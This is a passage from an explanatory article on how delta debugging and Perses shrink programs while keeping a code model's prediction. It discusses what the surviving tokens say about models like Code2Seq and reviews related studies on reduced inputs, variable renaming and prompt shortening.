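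`if` was common in the methods that delta debugging had shrunk for four of the ten names, but it remained in too few of the programs shrunk by Perses to count as common for any name. Removing an `if` statement means removing the keyword, brackets and body together, which is easy for Perses but hard for delta debugging, because it cuts the token sequence into equal pieces. Many of those `if`s were therefore probably left over from the search rather than evidence that the model used.

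A grammar can also preserve tokens that the model ignores, such as `void`, because every ordinary Java method needs a return type. For methods named `setUp` and `init`, `void` was the only token that Perses commonly left for Code2Seq. Treating it as evidence the model used would be the same mistake as attributing grass in a generated image to a neuron when it came from the image generator.

### One method, three remainders

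The 2022 papers include a method for which Code2Seq predicts the name `main`, and three reduced versions for which it predicts the same name. One of the reduced versions comes from delta debugging on single characters instead of tokens.

| Version | Code | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Original | a public static method, `f(String[] args)`, with two statements: the first sets a system property to a file name given as a string, and the second is `Main.main(args);` | 30 |
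| Delta debugging, characters | `d f(Sg[]r) {y(C,""); Main(ar); }` | 22 |
| Delta debugging, tokens | `void f(String[]args) { (""); (args); }` | 18 |
| Perses | `void f(String args) { }` | 8 |

The token version got stuck on `("");`. Deleting any one of those four tokens breaks the syntax, and the search apparently never tried deleting exactly those four together. Perses removed the whole statement at once.

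The three remainders suggest different explanations. The character version keeps `Main` and loses the name `args`, while the other two do the reverse. Either clue is apparently enough, so a remainder shows what is sufficient for a prediction, not what the model relied on in the full program. The original may have contained several sufficient clues, and each search happened to preserve one.

The Perses version is valid Java but hardly natural. Its `main` method takes a single string instead of the usual array of strings, and its body is empty.

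### Why the prediction survives

The 90% result has two possible explanations. The model may ignore most of the code, so deleting it makes no difference. Or the model may use much more of a complete program, but respond arbitrarily to fragments unlike anything in its training data. A reducer tries hundreds of fragments and keeps only those that give the original answer. If each fragment had a 10% chance of giving that answer by accident, 20 fragments would have an 88% chance of including at least one that did.

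Accidents of this kind are more plausible when a model chooses between two answers than when it chooses among hundreds of thousands of method names, so Code2Seq is unlikely to keep predicting `main` by chance. But a model can also be arbitrary by predicting the same answer after the evidence for it has been removed, because its training never taught it to lower its confidence.

*Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (Feng, Wallace and colleagues, 2018) found evidence of this in language tasks. One model answered "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" from a short passage. It gave the same answer when the question was cut to "did", and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. Feng and colleagues then trained their models further to be uncertain about reduced inputs. The average reduced question grew from 2.3 words to 5.0, and the Tesla question now shrank only to "spend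 Astor money on ?". Accuracy on ordinary questions did not fall. This suggests the one-word remainders mostly reflected how the models behave on strange inputs, although the extra training may also have changed which words the models used.

The evidence from images is mixed. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2020), Carter, Jain and colleagues reduced small photographs to 5% of their pixels while keeping the classifier's prediction. People could name the object in only 19% of these remnants. New networks trained and tested only on such remnants were about as accurate as networks using whole images, at roughly 93% to 95%, compared with 50% to 54% for random pixels. Carter and colleagues infer that the remnants contain real patterns in the data, which supports the first reading. But the original classifier's prediction determined which pixels were kept,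 so the positions of those pixels could reveal the class.

Another of their results favours the second reading. One network classified its own remnants with 94.8% accuracy, while a second network with the same design and training data reached only 25.8% on them. If the remnants contained what any network learns from photographs, the second network should have done much better.

For code, the best evidence comes from a renaming test in the 2022 papers. Rabin and colleagues took complete methods and renamed one variable at a time to `var`. They compared the results for all variables with those for "key" variables, which had survived in at least half of the reduced programs for that method name. Subtracting the results for key variables from the results for all variables gives the effect of renaming the rest.

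| Model and reducer | Prediction changed: key variable | Prediction changed: other variable |
|---|---|---|
| Code2Vec, delta debugging | 15% | 7% |
| Code2Vec, Perses | 18% | 7% |
| Code2Seq, delta debugging | 19% | 2% |
| Code2Seq, Perses | 38% | 3% |

The difference can't be due to strange code fragments, because these methods were complete. The tokens that survive reduction evidently matter in ordinary code too, and the ones Perses selects matter more. Still, renaming a key variable usually left the prediction unchanged, probably because the rest of the method contained other clues.

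Suneja, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *Probing Model Signal-Awareness via Prediction-Preserving Input Minimization*, found further support for the first reading in vulnerability detectors. They used delta debugging but gave the detectors only programs that compiled and contained no new bugs, because they considered it unfair to judge a model on random code. The search removed 39% to 46% of each program on average. The detectors had found nearly all the bugs in the Juliet programs, but in about 23% of those cases the reduced program no longer contained the bug and they still called it vulnerable. One such program had lost the assignment that overflowed a buffer but still had an endless loop, `for (;;)`.

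That program compiles but is still strange, so even this strict condition doesn't rule out the second reading. Suneja and colleagues reduced only programs that a detector had labeled vulnerable. If a detector labels most odd code vulnerable, reduction could remove the bug without changing the label. Reducing programs labeled safe would test this.

A more direct test would put the surviving tokens into complete, ordinary programs. For `main`, a researcher could write several methods that take `String[] args` but do unrelated things. If Code2Seq predicts `main` for all of them, it ignores the body. If it predicts names that describe what the methods do, the result from the empty method was misleading. The reverse test would keep the original body and change only the parameter. Researchers could also train several copies of a model and check whether each makes the same predictions on the others'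 shortened programs.

Another option is to train the detector on small programs so that they are familiar to it. *Data-Driven AI Model Signal-Awareness Enhancement and Introspection* (2021) describes simplifying programs without changing whether they are vulnerable, then adding them to a detector's training data. If predictions survived far fewer deletions after such training, as in the language tasks, that would support the second reading.

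### Reduction on newer models

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to repeat the comparison between delta debugging and Perses on a current code model. *Enabling Global, Human-Centered Explanations for LLMs* (2025) comes fairly close to the original idea. It looks for the smallest set of earlier tokens that preserves a code model's next-token prediction, then groups those tokens by their role in the program. In one example, the set for predicting `else` included `if`, as expected, but also `self`, `context` and a line break.

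*CodeCrash* (2025) alters programs or adds misleading text to them instead of shrinking them. In one task, language models had to find an input that would make a program produce a given output. Two kinds of alteration lowered their performance by an average of 27% and 20%. Some misleading messages did not lower performance, apparently because they suggested a valid input and let the model skip part of the program. A model that ignored nearly everything in a program would not react this way, but sensitivity to misleading text does not show that a model follows the code.

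The most recent use of delta debugging shrinks a prompt instead of a program. In *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026) started with a worked example that shows a language model how to turn descriptions of Python functions into logical formulas. They deleted text as long as the model still gave the same formulas for two test requests. Across six open models with 8 to 72 billion parameters, each run at two levels of randomness, they removed between 38% and 87% of the characters. Labels such as "P1" and "C1" survived more often than explanations of how one example related to the next.

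They also gave each model's shortened prompt to the other five. With randomness off, the prompt from Qwen-2.5-32B shrank to about 63 tokens, and no other model could use it. With some randomness, the search for the same model stopped at about 97 tokens, and all five others could use the result, with an average accuracy of 93%. Alfageeh and colleagues conclude that aggressive shortening fits a prompt to one model's peculiarities. This pattern may not be general, because all 12 runs started from the same prompt, but it suggests that both readings could be partly right. The first deletions may remove text that no model needs, while the last ones depend on how a particular model responds to fragments.

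Newer reducers could also produce more natural programs. *Perses* and delta debugging can only delete parts of a program. *Semantic-aware and Self-improving Program Reduction via Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a system that uses language models to reason about each program and reuse strategies that worked before. Such a reducer could replace a long method with a short one that a programmer might write, but it would be harder to tell whether a clue in the result came from the original program or from the model that rewrote it.
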